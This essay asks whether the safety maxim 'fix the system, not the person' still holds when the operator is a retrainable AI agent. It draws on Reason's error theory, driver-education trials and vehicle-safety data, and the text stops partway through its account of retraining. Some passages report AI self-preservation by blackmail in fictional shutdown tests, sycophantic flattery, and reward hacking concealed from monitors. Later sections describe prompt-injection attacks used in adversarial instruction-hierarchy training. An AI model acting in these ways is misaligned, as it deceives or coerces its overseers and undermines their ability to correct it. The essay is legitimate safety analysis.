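# Whether "fix the system, not the person" holds when the operator can be retrained

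## What does "fix the system, not the person" claim, and what evidence built it?

"Fix the system, not the person" is a maxim of safety work. It means that after someone makes a harmful mistake, an organisation prevents more harm by changing the equipment, procedures and surroundings than by correcting that person. Specialists in road safety, aviation and medicine developed the idea over the second half of the twentieth century, and one of their reasons was that people are hard to change.

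That reason looks weaker when the operator is software. Here, "operator" means whoever or whatever carries out the task at the moment of action, such as a driver, a nurse, an automated driver or an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to do things like run commands, edit files or send messages). A developer can change an AI agent directly and apply the change to every copy at once, which no hospital can do with its nurses. How much of the maxim still holds depends on what its proponents claimed and how good their evidence was.

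### Reason's two approaches

The usual reference is *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short essay by the British psychologist James Reason that describes two ways of managing mistakes in hospitals. The person approach focuses on the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and attributes them to forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or poor motivation. It tries to make individuals behave less variably through posters that appeal to fear, more written procedures, discipline, threats of litigation, blame and retraining. So a developer who responds to an AI agent's mistake by training the model further is following the person approach in Reason's sense, even if nobody blames anyone.

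The system approach assumes that people are fallible and that errors will happen even in the best organisations. Reason treats an error as a consequence of recurring traps in the workplace and the organisational processes that create them. The countermeasures assume that "we cannot change the human condition", although we can change the conditions in which people work. He gives no data for this second assumption, but he does give other reasons.

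One argument for fixing the system is that the best staff often make the worst mistakes, so a search for weak performers misses much of the danger. Reason cites aviation maintenance, hands-on work similar to medicine, where some 90% of quality lapses were found to be blameless. He adds that mishaps fall into patterns because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so a hospital that only replaces the person leaves the next one exposed to the same error.

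*To Err is Human* (Institute of Medicine, 2000) describes a nurse a few weeks into her job who set up three drug pumps before a heart procedure. One was a slightly different model from the ones she knew. The anaesthesiologist usually checked the pumps, but he was running late from another operation and only glanced at them. During surgery one pump let its drug flow freely, and the patient received an overdose but suffered no lasting harm. The review committee could not establish the cause, and neither the nurse nor the anaesthesiologist knew whether a pump could have a built-in mechanism to prevent free flow. The Institute wrote that a typical response would have been to retrain the nurse in assembling the equipment. That would have left the pump's design, the team's communication, the operating schedule and the induction of new staff unchanged, and the error would probably have happened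 again. The case is only an illustration, but it shows why retraining one nurse would have achieved little, because the hospital would have had to repeat the training for every nurse who used that pump.

Reason also argued that an organisation can find its traps only if staff report mishaps and near misses, and that staff who expect punishment have a strong incentive to keep quiet. He thought that the lack of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster.

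A hazardous technology also has layers of defence, such as alarms, physical barriers, automatic shutdowns, human checks and procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but these holes open, close and move. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many layers briefly line up. Reason divides the causes of the holes into active failures, which are unsafe acts by people at the front line, and latent conditions, such as understaffing, an untrustworthy alarm or an unworkable procedure. Designers and managers create latent conditions, which may lie dormant for years. Managers can seldom foresee the exact form of the next active failure, but they can find and fix a latent condition before it hurts anyone. A working barrier also stops a harmful action regardless of who took it or why, so it helps even against errors that nobody has thought of yet.

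The slogan oversimplifies Reason's essay. He wanted managers to work on the person as well as the team, the task, the workplace and the institution. He admired high reliability organisations, such as nuclear aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which train their staff to recognise errors and recover from them. He also counted human variability as a safeguard, because people adapt when events depart from the plan. He objected to managers spending most of their resources on making individuals less fallible.

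### How US road safety turned from the driver to the car

In 2000 Reason still described the person approach as the dominant tradition in medicine. In American road safety, the argument against it was by then forty years old. Officials had long blamed crashes mainly on drivers and responded with education and enforcement. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a US senator, attacked that view in a 1959 magazine article that presented road deaths as an epidemic and drew attention to car design. William Haddon, a physician, applied the methods of epidemiology to crash injuries. Ralph Nader made the case to the public in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). According to ABC 17 News, he faulted the government for vehicle standards so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set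 safety standards for new vehicles, and Haddon became the first head of the agency responsible for them.

Haddon distinguished active protection, which requires the user to act, from passive protection, which works automatically. A seat belt is active because the occupant must fasten it on every trip. Air bags, padded dashboards and steering columns that give way under the driver's chest are passive. Haddon preferred passive protection because active protection depends on millions of people making the right choice every day. The hierarchy of controls, which ranks workplace safety measures from removing the hazard down to rules and protective equipment, rests on a similar preference.

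But Congress kept trying to improve drivers. Williams, Preusser and Ledingham (2009) point out in *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*, a review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the Highway Safety Act, also passed in 1966, named driver education as a major countermeasure and offered the states matching funds for it. From then on the federal government backed both approaches, and it later evaluated both.

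### What happened when researchers tested driver education

Enrolment in high-school driver education had already grown from about 200,000 students in 1947 to about 1.3 million in 1967. Early studies encouraged the growth, and a 1964 review of 30 of them found that the courses were associated with fewer crashes. But many of the studies compared teenagers who chose a course with teenagers who did not, and volunteers tend to be safer drivers anyway. When researchers in 1966 adjusted for factors such as intelligence and social class, the difference in collisions disappeared.

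NHTSA tried to settle the matter with a randomised trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, at a cost of more than $4 million. The course designers identified over 1,700 driving behaviours, asked safety experts to rate the importance of each, and built a new course, the Safe Performance Curriculum, around those rated high or moderate. It took more than 70 hours, some of them at night, in classrooms, in simulators, on a closed track and on the road, compared with 30 hours of class and six behind the wheel in the standard high-school course. A second group took a minimal course of about 20 hours that taught only what the licence test required, and a control group received no formal teaching. The researchers sorted 16,338 volunteers by sex, grades and social background, then randomly assigned roughly 5,450 to each group, enough to detect a difference of about 15% in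 crash rates.

Several teams analysed the data, and Williams and colleagues compare their findings. The analyses that kept every student in their randomly assigned group found either no effect or harm. In one, from 1986, students assigned to the full curriculum had a significantly higher risk of crashes and traffic violations than the controls, probably because the course put more teenagers on the road sooner. Roberts (2001), in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, reports that 87% of the driver-education students in DeKalb obtained a licence, against 84.3% of the controls. The gap was far wider in a New Zealand trial, where boys who took the course had a licence after 111 days, compared with 300 days for boys who did not. For girls, the figures were 105 and 415 days.

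The original project report had been more favourable. Stock, Weaver and colleagues (1983), in *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project*, found fewer crashes and violations among the trained students during their first six months of licensed driving. But that comparison included only students who had obtained a licence, and the courses affected who obtained one and when, so it lost the benefit of random assignment. Licensed students in the control group also drove more, which could account for their extra crashes. And the minimal course did as well as the 70-hour one, which would be odd if the teaching was what helped.

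Later trials mostly support the more pessimistic reading. Trials in Australia (about 800 young men) and New Zealand (788 students) found no significant difference in crashes between trained and untrained groups. In Sweden, learners who had professional instruction as well as their parents' teaching had more collisions in the first year, fewer in the second, and no advantage over the two years together. Denmark is the main exception. After it introduced a compulsory new course in 1986, crashes fell by 35% among the drivers affected, compared with 17% among unaffected older drivers. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but it is hard to dismiss. The AAA Foundation's *Evaluation of Beginner Driver Education Programs* also favours the courses. It covered 94,342 Oregon teenagers and found 4.3% fewer collisions and 39.3% fewer traffic convictions among those who had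 taken driver education. However, the teenagers were not randomly assigned, and a 4% gap in collisions could easily arise if safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for the courses.

Courses for people who already hold a licence have done no better. Cochrane, a network that pools the results of health research, found 24 randomised trials of them, 23 in the United States and one in Sweden. Most tested remedial courses for drivers with poor records. *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road traffic crashes* reports that drivers who took a course crashed 98% as often as drivers who did not (relative risk 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01), so any true benefit is unlikely to exceed 4%. Traffic offences fell slightly more (0.96). Only four trials reported injury crashes, and their combined estimate pointed towards harm but was too imprecise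 to mean much (1.12, interval 0.88 to 1.41). The word "strong" in the title overstates the evidence, because the reviewers judged the remedial trials to be of poor quality. They also saw signs of publication bias, which usually makes a treatment look better than it is, so correcting for it would probably make the courses look worse.

The DeKalb students did gain knowledge and skill, as NHTSA acknowledges, so these results don't mean that people cannot change. But nobody has yet established that such gains lead to safer driving in the long run. Williams and colleagues think the courses were too short, spent most of their hours on handling the car, and reached teenagers who mainly wanted a licence and whose friends and attitudes shaped their driving more than any lesson did. The trials tested only a few dozen hours of teaching, which is little compared with years of habit.

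### What vehicle technology achieved, and what laws achieved

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimates that seat belts, air bags, stronger door locks and other safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012.

The number comes from a model. NHTSA had published 82 evaluations of individual standards and technologies, which estimated how far each one cut deaths relative to vehicles built just before its introduction. Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars of 1960 design. Energy-absorbing steering columns reduce such deaths by 12.1%, three-point belts cut what remains by 42%, and air bags cut the rest by 25.3%:

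1,000 × 0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747 ≈ 381

The model does this in reverse. It starts from the 381 recorded deaths in the example, removes the technologies one at a time, and calculates that 619 other drivers survived because of them. The total depends on the accuracy of the percentages, which come from statistical comparisons of crash records, not randomised trials. Kahane also wrote the report for the agency that sets the standards. Later work supports the same conclusion. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019 at more than 860,000. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, put benefits at $17.3 trillion and costs at just over $1 trillion. They attributed 63% of the net benefit to legal requirements and the rest to equipment that manufacturers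 fitted voluntarily.

Occupant deaths per mile travelled fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, and better cars explain only part of that fall. Kahane attributes a 56% cut in risk to the vehicle and a 57% cut to everything else, including roads, emergency medicine, campaigns against drunk driving and changes in who was driving (the two cuts multiply, since 0.44 × 0.43 is about 0.19). From 1983 onwards, the vehicle accounts for most of the improvement. But "everything else" combines policy with demography and the state of the economy, so it doesn't measure how well attempts to change drivers worked.

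The vehicle's share also contains a good deal of driver behaviour. The table takes Kahane's estimates for 2012 and sorts them by Haddon's distinction.

| Technology | Estimated lives saved in 2012 | Must someone act on each trip? |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 | Yes |
| Frontal air bags | 2,930 | No |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 2,407 | No |
| Side-impact protection, including side air bags | 1,512 | No |
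| Electronic stability control | 1,362 | No |
| Safer instrument panels and interior padding | 1,350 | No |
| Improved door locks | 1,127 | No |
| Child safety seats | 357 | Yes |
| All others | about 1,090 | No |

About 57% of the lives saved in 2012 depended on someone fastening a restraint. Kahane's estimate includes some lives that belts saved indirectly. NHTSA's official count of lives that belts saved directly that year is lower, at 12,174, but by either count belts saved far more lives than any other device. Over the whole period, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belts Save Lives*, belts saved 329,715 people, more than all other vehicle technologies combined.

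For years many Americans didn't wear those belts. New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to wear them in 1984, and other states followed. Vehicle technologies saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988, the steepest rise in Kahane's series. The belts were already in the cars, so the gain came from people changing a habit once the law required it. Enforcement seems to matter too, since belt use is lower, at 83%, in states where police may not stop a driver solely for an unfastened belt.

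Alcohol-impaired driving declined too, from more than 40% of road deaths in 1984 to 31% in 2012. Kahane considers laws and programmes against it the most important of the behavioural measures, although the falling share does not by itself prove that the laws caused the decline.

Graduated licensing, which lets novices drive under supervision first and adds riskier conditions such as night driving in stages, has firmer support. NHTSA's *A Fresh Look at the State of Driver Education in America* cites multiple studies in which it reduced crashes among 16- and 17-year-old drivers. Some jurisdictions let teenagers who had completed driver education leave the scheme early, and IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reports that this raised crash rates. In 1993 Louisiana began requiring a 26-hour course for anyone who wanted a licence at 15. Crashes per head among 15-year-olds fell by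 11% to 20% because about a third fewer of them obtained licences, but crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose.

The traffic record therefore supports a narrower claim than "fix the system, not the person". Reason lists the threat of punishment under the person approach, so the success of the belt laws counts in favour of the approach he criticised. Graduated licensing combines the two approaches, because it limits the conditions in which novices drive but relies on them to respect the limits. Courses achieved little, but enforced rules changed drivers' behaviour considerably, and redesigned cars protected people even when their behaviour had not changed.

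### How developers train and deploy an AI agent

Changing an AI agent is different from teaching a teenager. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers stored in files, many billions of them in the biggest models. No single line in those files contains a rule such as "do not delete the customer's data". Any tendency to follow that rule is spread across the weights, and training changes the tendency by changing the weights.

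Pretraining comes first. The developer starts with random weights and feeds the model an enormous quantity of text. At each position the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that really came next, and the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows as *p* shrinks. The program then works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the penalty, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

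new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the penalty)

After a vast number of such steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including text nobody would want from an assistant. Fine-tuning repeats the same calculation on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to requests, which makes the model more likely to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and its attempts are scored by human raters, by another model that predicts what raters would prefer, or by an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. It can reward only what the score measures, which may differ from what the developer intended.

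Retraining an operator of this kind means changing the software itself in order to change its behaviour, commonly through further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so an agent won't learn from a mistake unless the developer retrains it or somebody adds a warning to the text it reads. Once the developer releases new weights, every copy that loads them has the same change.

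A model alone only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software that supplies the user's task, a list of tools and a set of instructions. When the model requests a tool, for example to run a command, the software runs the command and returns the output. The model then makes its next request, and this repeats until the task ends. Instructions are rules in text, such as "ask before deleting anything", and they work only if the agent follows them, just as a seat belt works only if the driver buckles it. Permissions determine which files, accounts and networks the software lets the agent reach. Developers can also run the agent in an isolated environment, away from anything valuable. These external constraints, like an air bag, do not depend on the operator's cooperation, though they can have gaps. Similarly, an automated driver has software that steers the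 car and limits on where the car may go. Waymo, the US driverless-taxi company, has changed both.

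## Which of its reasons still apply when the operator is software?

A software company might ask an AI agent to clear out old test data and give it a password that opens both the test database and the live one, which holds customers' orders. If the agent mistakes the live database for the test copy and deletes everything, the developer could retrain the model to check which database it has reached before deleting anything, or the company could take the password away.

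"Fix the system, not the person" contains two pieces of advice that have different implications here, although it seems to favour taking the password away. The first, which can be called the upstream reading, is that investigators should look beyond the last actor for the causes of an accident. The second, the surroundings reading, is that managers should leave the operator alone and change the conditions around it.

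James Reason wrote that virtually all unsafe acts have a causal history that runs back in time and up through the levels of an organisation. Followers of the person approach often look no further than acts like those of the Chernobyl operators, who broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Reason compared unsafe acts to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if people swat them one by one, and argued that it is better to drain the swamps where they breed.

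The upstream reading would hold even if people were easy to change. If a hospital could have changed every nurse overnight, the drug pump in the Institute of Medicine's case could still have let the drug flow freely.

The surroundings reading compares remedies, so it does depend on how hard the operator is to change. A simple model shows how:

harmful events = tasks × chance of an error per task × chance that the defences miss it

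Suppose an operator performs a million tasks and makes an error in one of every 10,000, and the defences miss one error in ten. Ten harmful events get through. Cutting the error rate tenfold would leave one, and so would making the defences ten times better, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer fixing the system. That preference came from experience, because driver courses barely reduced the error rate while redesigned cars reduced the harm. A developer who could cut an agent's error rate tenfold in a week would have much less reason to prefer fixing the system.

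### Retraining as an upstream fix

Retraining can also count as an upstream fix. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from the pilot's act back to supervision and company policy. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. Cognitive errors, such as overlooking a message, are closest to the harm. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information that reaches the agent. System factors are choices in development and design, including training data and methods, standing instructions and the code around the model.

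In the database case, mistaking one database for the other was the cognitive error, and the password that opened both was a contextual factor. A system factor might be that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks and never penalised an unchecked deletion. This would be a latent condition in Reason's sense, since it came from a designer's decision and had no effect until the model encountered the shared password. Only the developer can remove it, by retraining the model.

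Such conditions can be hard to see from the act alone. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the flattery.

But a developer can also retrain a model without looking for what caused the fault. It might add a few hundred examples in which the agent declines to delete a live database, and stop there. That is a training fix, meaning retraining aimed at one known fault. If the developer instead finds that its scoring rewarded every irreversible shortcut, and changes the scoring, it has corrected some of the conditions that produce such faults. Both approaches produce new weights, and a company could describe both as "we retrained the model".

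Paradies (2025), in *AI Mistakes*, argues that developers respond to AI errors the way organisations have long responded to accidents. After an accident, organisations usually discipline someone, retrain staff or write a new rule, and he says decades of investigations show that these measures often fail to prevent a recurrence. When an AI system errs, developers retrain the model, adjust the data or add rules. He thinks these fixes often leave the cause in place because nobody has asked which data, design choices or failures of oversight produced the error.

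He is right that retraining can take the place of an investigation. But the article gives no results from AI systems, and it promotes his company's courses in accident investigation. He also assumes that training is as weak a remedy for a model as for a person, though he leaves open whether AI's reliability will prove "more like man or machine". Retraining is often the only way to correct two of the causes he wants investigators to find, data patterns and design choices. His argument is therefore a reason not to retrain without a diagnosis, but it doesn't show how well retraining works after a good one.

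### Changing every copy at once

Reason put the premise about people more cautiously in *Understanding adverse events* (1995) than he did in 2000, writing that human fallibility "can be moderated, but it cannot be eliminated". This version applies better to software. A developer can change a model, but unless retraining removes every dangerous error, somebody still has to plan for the ones that remain. Reason divided error management into limiting how often errors happen and building systems that tolerate them and contain the damage, and retraining the operator does only the first.

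How easy the operator is to change also depends on who is trying to change it. *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (Andrikopoulos, 2026) describes AI assistants from the viewpoint of a systems engineer who uses them. It compares the weights to a computer chip, fixed at the factory, and choosing a model to choosing a processor. The company with the deleted database is probably in the same position as that engineer. It can pick another model, rewrite the instructions or change the permissions, but it cannot retrain the model it rents unless the supplier offers fine-tuning. For most organisations that use agents, then, the operator is still hard to change, so the old advice to fix the system applies with little amendment.

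Driver education had to start again with each year's teenagers, whereas an engineer who improved a steering column protected everyone who later drove the car. Retraining gives a developer the same advantage, because every copy of the model gets the new weights without being trained separately and keeps them between tasks. Retraining also spreads faster. Vehicle standards applied to new cars and took years to work through the fleet, but a developer can move every user of an online agent to new weights in a day.

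Retrained agents still have to act safely on each task. The software usually picks at random among tokens to which the model assigns a high probability, so the same request can lead to different actions. Andrikopoulos recommends that engineers judge such a system by its rare bad outputs, as they would judge a trading system by its slowest responses, because an average hides the cases that do damage. If a retrained agent wrongly deleted data in one task out of 100,000, and its copies carried out a million tasks a day, they would still make about ten wrong deletions daily. A retrained agent resembles an air bag in how the improvement reaches users, but in use it is closer to a seat belt, because protection depends on the operator doing the right thing every time.

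### What a repeated error shows

Reason took a recurring error as a sign of a problem in the workplace, and the inference works because people differ. If ten nurses of varying experience all misassemble the same pump, the pump is the obvious thing they have in common. Ten copies of an agent also share their weights, so ten wrong deletions could come from the confusing databases, the model, or both.

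An investigator can separate these explanations by varying one thing at a time. The investigator can first put a different model in the same setting, with the same password and task. If that model also deletes live data, the setting is probably at fault. The investigator can then put the original model in a setting where the databases have clear names and separate passwords, and see whether it still deletes without checking. Neither test is conclusive, since developers train their models on overlapping material and two models may share a weakness. But the comparison provides some of the evidence that Reason already had because people vary.

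James Reason's remark that the best people often make the worst mistakes has no close counterpart in software, because identical copies of a model are neither better nor worse than one another. Versions do differ, and Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to record the exact model and system version so that investigators can group incidents from the same system. They also want developers to log changes to training and to the surrounding code, which would show whether a fault began with an update.

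Similar-looking incidents can also have different causes. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two crashes by the same self-driving vehicle that did similar harm, where one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. If a database filed both as collisions, they would look like one recurring fault that could perhaps be fixed with one round of retraining.

The fault may also lie outside the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) analyses 385 faults in real agent systems and finds 34 types. Many of the faults were simple programming mistakes that weak error handling and sparse logging made hard to diagnose. In the database case, the agent may have requested the test database while a script with the wrong default setting connected it to the live one and reported no error. The model would look careless in the logs, but retraining it would not fix the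 script.

### Blame and the early end of an inquiry

Reason's warning that fear of punishment silences staff does not seem to apply to a software agent, because it has no job to lose. Software can also record each command the agent runs, which would give investigators better evidence than hospitals usually have.

But the people around the agent still have reasons to keep quiet. James Reason observed that managers benefit from separating an individual's unsafe act from the institution's responsibility, and a company can do that with a model as easily as with a nurse. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Some records are also deleted or never kept. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing.

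Training can even produce something like a frightened employee's silence. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others on reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking could lead it to keep reward hacking without mentioning it. The penalty works by making the revealing text less probable, not by causing fear, but investigators still lose the evidence. Part of Reason's case against punishment therefore still applies, as advice on what developers should avoid penalising.

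Retraining can also end an inquiry too soon. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out that anyone searching for the causes of an accident needs a practical rule for when to stop, because there is always an earlier cause. Inquiries typically stopped at the pilot, the process operator or the train driver, and Rasmussen linked this habit to the great effort put into better training schemes and safety campaigns.

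It is tempting to end an investigation at "model error, retrained" because the phrase names both a cause and a remedy. The temptation probably grows as retraining gets cheaper. A hospital that had to retrain 500 nurses might ask whether a new pump would cost less, while a developer with a training run already scheduled can add some examples and move on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring businesses against harm from agents, warns against stopping at "the chatbot hallucinated". Poisoned training data, an attacker's prompt and a badly written standing instruction can all cause such an error, and each needs a different remedy. The proposal also concedes that a complete analysis of the model's internals is unlikely to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and developers guard their models. Without that analysis, it is easier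 to settle for a vague verdict about the model, and the parts that investigators can examine, such as permissions and logs, become more valuable.

### Defences against errors of any origin

This reason applies almost unchanged to software. Suppose the agent's account can read the live database but cannot delete from it. That limit prevents deletion whether the model misreads a name, a script connects it to the wrong place, or someone plants text in a file that the agent then treats as an instruction (prompt injection). Training the model to check database names addresses only the misreading. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning the use of agents in organisations, applies the same reasoning to guardrails, which it defines as software that inspects text or tool requests and blocks those that break a policy. Because a guardrail may miss a violation, the framework recommends that organisations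 enforce important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation where feasible. It also requires teams to justify each extra layer, because every layer adds cost, delay and new ways to fail.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards working alongside an AI system that catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, 8% of hazards (0.2 × 0.4) get past both, and together they catch 92%. These figures are calculated, not measured. If the AI system missed every hazard that the person missed, the pair would catch 80%, the same as the person alone.

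Two copies of one model are a poor choice for checking each other's work. A company might have a second copy approve each deletion, but the same weights could misread the same database name, and a bad update would reach both copies at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards. Two nurses who took the same course and check each other have some of the same problem, but they don't think identically. Reason's argument for layered defences therefore holds for software only if some of the layers are not the same software.

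### Where retraining sits in the hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls turns this preference into a ranking. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, lists five levels. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by changing a process so it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from workers, and the best ones need little action from users and prevent them from interfering. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or slower production lines. Protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last because it works only when people wear it correctly and consistently.

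NIOSH prefers the top three levels because they control exposure "without significant human interaction", and it puts training in the fourth. But NIOSH wrote its ranking for workers exposed to a hazard. The agent in the database case does the work, like a worker, but is also the source of the danger, like the solvent, so retraining it may not belong in the fourth level just because training a worker does.

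If the agent is the hazard, retraining looks like substitution, because the developer replaces one operator everywhere with another that is less likely to delete live data. NIOSH advises employers to compare a substitute's new risks with the original ones and to consider how the substitute will combine with everything else in the workplace. A developer who releases new weights should do the same.

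If the delete command is the hazard, retraining looks like an administrative control, because the retrained agent has the same password and can run the same command. Replacing solvent with plant-based ink removes the solvent from the whole print run. Retraining makes deletion less likely, but the agent can still delete the database on any task where its training fails to produce the right action.

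Practitioners classify retraining differently as well. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, puts it among the technical controls for AI in machines such as robots and aircraft, and recommends simulation and monitoring to check that it worked. Paradies puts it with courses and rules. The Canadian Medical Protective Association's *Action Hierarchy Tool* for health-care providers lists "software enhancements, modifications" after forcing functions, such as connectors that fit only the right way, and alongside measures such as extra staff and independent double checks. That entry presumably refers to ordinary hospital software, which is more predictable than a language model, so it only loosely supports giving retraining a middle rank.

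The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces work by John McDermid and colleagues, who ask whether "guardrails" is too simple an idea for controlling AI risks and look to safety engineering for more specific strategies. Their doubt seems justified, because people use the word both for a filter that may miss a dangerous request and for a permission that the agent cannot override. The filter is weaker than the permission for the same reason that training is weaker than a barrier.

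The middle rank is the most defensible for retraining. NIOSH favours the upper levels because they don't rely on someone behaving correctly each time. A retrained agent still has to behave correctly, so retraining belongs below engineering controls. It belongs above courses for human staff because it reaches every copy and the copies do not forget it between tasks. How far above depends on how much retraining changes behaviour in practice, which has to be tested by experiment.

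### Instructions

After the deletion, the quickest response would be to add "Never delete live data" to the agent's instructions. This resembles an external constraint in that the company can write it in a minute without changing the weights. But it works more like retraining, because it has an effect only through the model's own calculations. It is also equivalent to the extra written procedures that Reason assigned to the person approach, and under NIOSH's scheme it would be an administrative control.

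Andrikopoulos calls instructions "hints, not law". He argues that an ordinary computer setting either takes effect or returns an error, whereas an instruction only makes compliance more likely. Two contradictory instructions produce no error message, only less predictable behaviour. Instructions do influence agents. He cites a study by Lulla and others of 124 proposed code changes, in which the median running time was 28.6% lower when agents had a file of project instructions. But the study measured efficiency, so it doesn't show how reliably agents obey a prohibition.

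Andrikopoulos himself ranks instructions last among controls. He ranks types first, which are rules about data that a program must satisfy before it can run. A programmer could, for example, define the live database as a kind of object that has no delete function. Automated tests come next, and then software that prevents a model from producing output in the wrong format. He recommends starting with a written rule after an incident and replacing it with an automatic check wherever possible. An automatic check also records each action it blocks. A written rule that works leaves no record because the error never happens, so a later reviewer may delete it as useless. Andrikopoulos bases all this on three cases from his own work, which he says cannot show how large the benefit is.

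How well an agent follows instructions also depends on its training. Ezell and colleagues describe a method in which developers train models to give standing instructions priority over text from users and tools. A company that relies on an instruction therefore also relies on the developer's training, and an update could make the model follow that instruction more or less reliably even if the wording stays the same.

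The table lists possible fixes for the deleted database, with retraining in the middle position argued for above.

| Level | Fix | What must still go right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Let the agent work only on invented data, with no password or network route to the live database | Nobody connects the two later |
| Substitution | Replace permanent deletion with a command that hides records for 30 days | Someone notices the mistake in time |
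| Engineering control | Give the agent an account that cannot delete, or have the database refuse large deletions until a person approves them | The permissions have no gaps, and the person reads the request |
| Retraining | Train the model to check which database it has reached before it deletes | The trained behaviour appears on every task, including unfamiliar ones |
| Administrative control | Write "Never delete live data" in the instructions | The agent follows the instruction every time |
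| Protective equipment | Keep automatic backups that the agent cannot reach | The backups are complete, and staff can restore them |

Backups should rank above the bottom row of the hierarchy of controls. Like a respirator, they limit the harm after other measures have failed, but nobody has to remember to put them on. NIOSH notes that engineering controls often cost more at the start than training or protective equipment, and that elimination can be hard to add to an existing process. Unlike in a factory, though, elimination here can be as simple as taking away a password, which takes minutes, far less time than retraining a model.

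The password is easy to remove only because this agent didn't need it. If the company had asked the agent to delete the records of customers who had closed their accounts, the agent would have needed permission to delete from the live database. The company could cap the number of deletions and keep backups, but no simple permission would limit the agent to the right customers. The company would have to rely on the model's judgement to choose them, and although instructions can guide that judgement, only retraining can improve it.

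## How much can retraining change an AI agent's behaviour?

Suppose the company asks its agent to delete the records of closed accounts, and the agent sometimes deletes the records of customers who have only paused their accounts. The developer decides to try fixing this by retraining the agent.

### How a developer makes a training fix

The developer first defines the fault precisely enough to score it, for example "deletes a record without reading the account's status". It also needs a theory of the cause, because if training rewards the fault, adding good examples leaves that reward in place. Anthropic had to look for a cause after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional workplace tests in 2025 to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such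 conduct or whether training had never covered it. They mostly blamed the gap in coverage, because nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools.

Next, the developer collects cases. There are usually too few real incidents, so another model can write thousands of variations, such as one where two customers share a name or one where a note wrongly lists every account as closed. The set must also include cases where deletion is correct, because otherwise the model being trained could get a perfect score by never deleting anything.

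The developer can then fine-tune the model on transcripts of an agent handling each case well, or use reinforcement learning to reward attempts that remove only the right records. With reinforcement learning, the model has to find its own way of doing the job.

Finally, the developer tests the new weights on cases that the model did not train on, preferably from a different source, because a model can learn the quirks of its training cases. The developer also tests unrelated abilities, such as mathematics and ordinary conversation. The same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, so a change that makes deletions safer can make something else worse. If the model does badly on either kind of test, the developer revises the training cases or the training method, then trains and tests again.

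### Resisting planted instructions

Prompt injection suits this procedure because the harm starts when the model obeys the wrong text. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the provider's own message first, then the application developer's, the user's, and finally any text that tools return, such as a web page. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow this order.

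Each training case had a high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checked whether the answer obeyed the rule. A second model, which had no safety training, filled the slot with an attack. It tried the attack on GPT-5-Mini and revised the wording based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answered the final attack several times, and training rewarded the answers that passed the check. The attacks became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved, because the attacker always practised on the latest version. The researchers kept the rules easy to follow so that a failure would mean the model had obeyed the wrong instruction, rather than that the task was too difficult.

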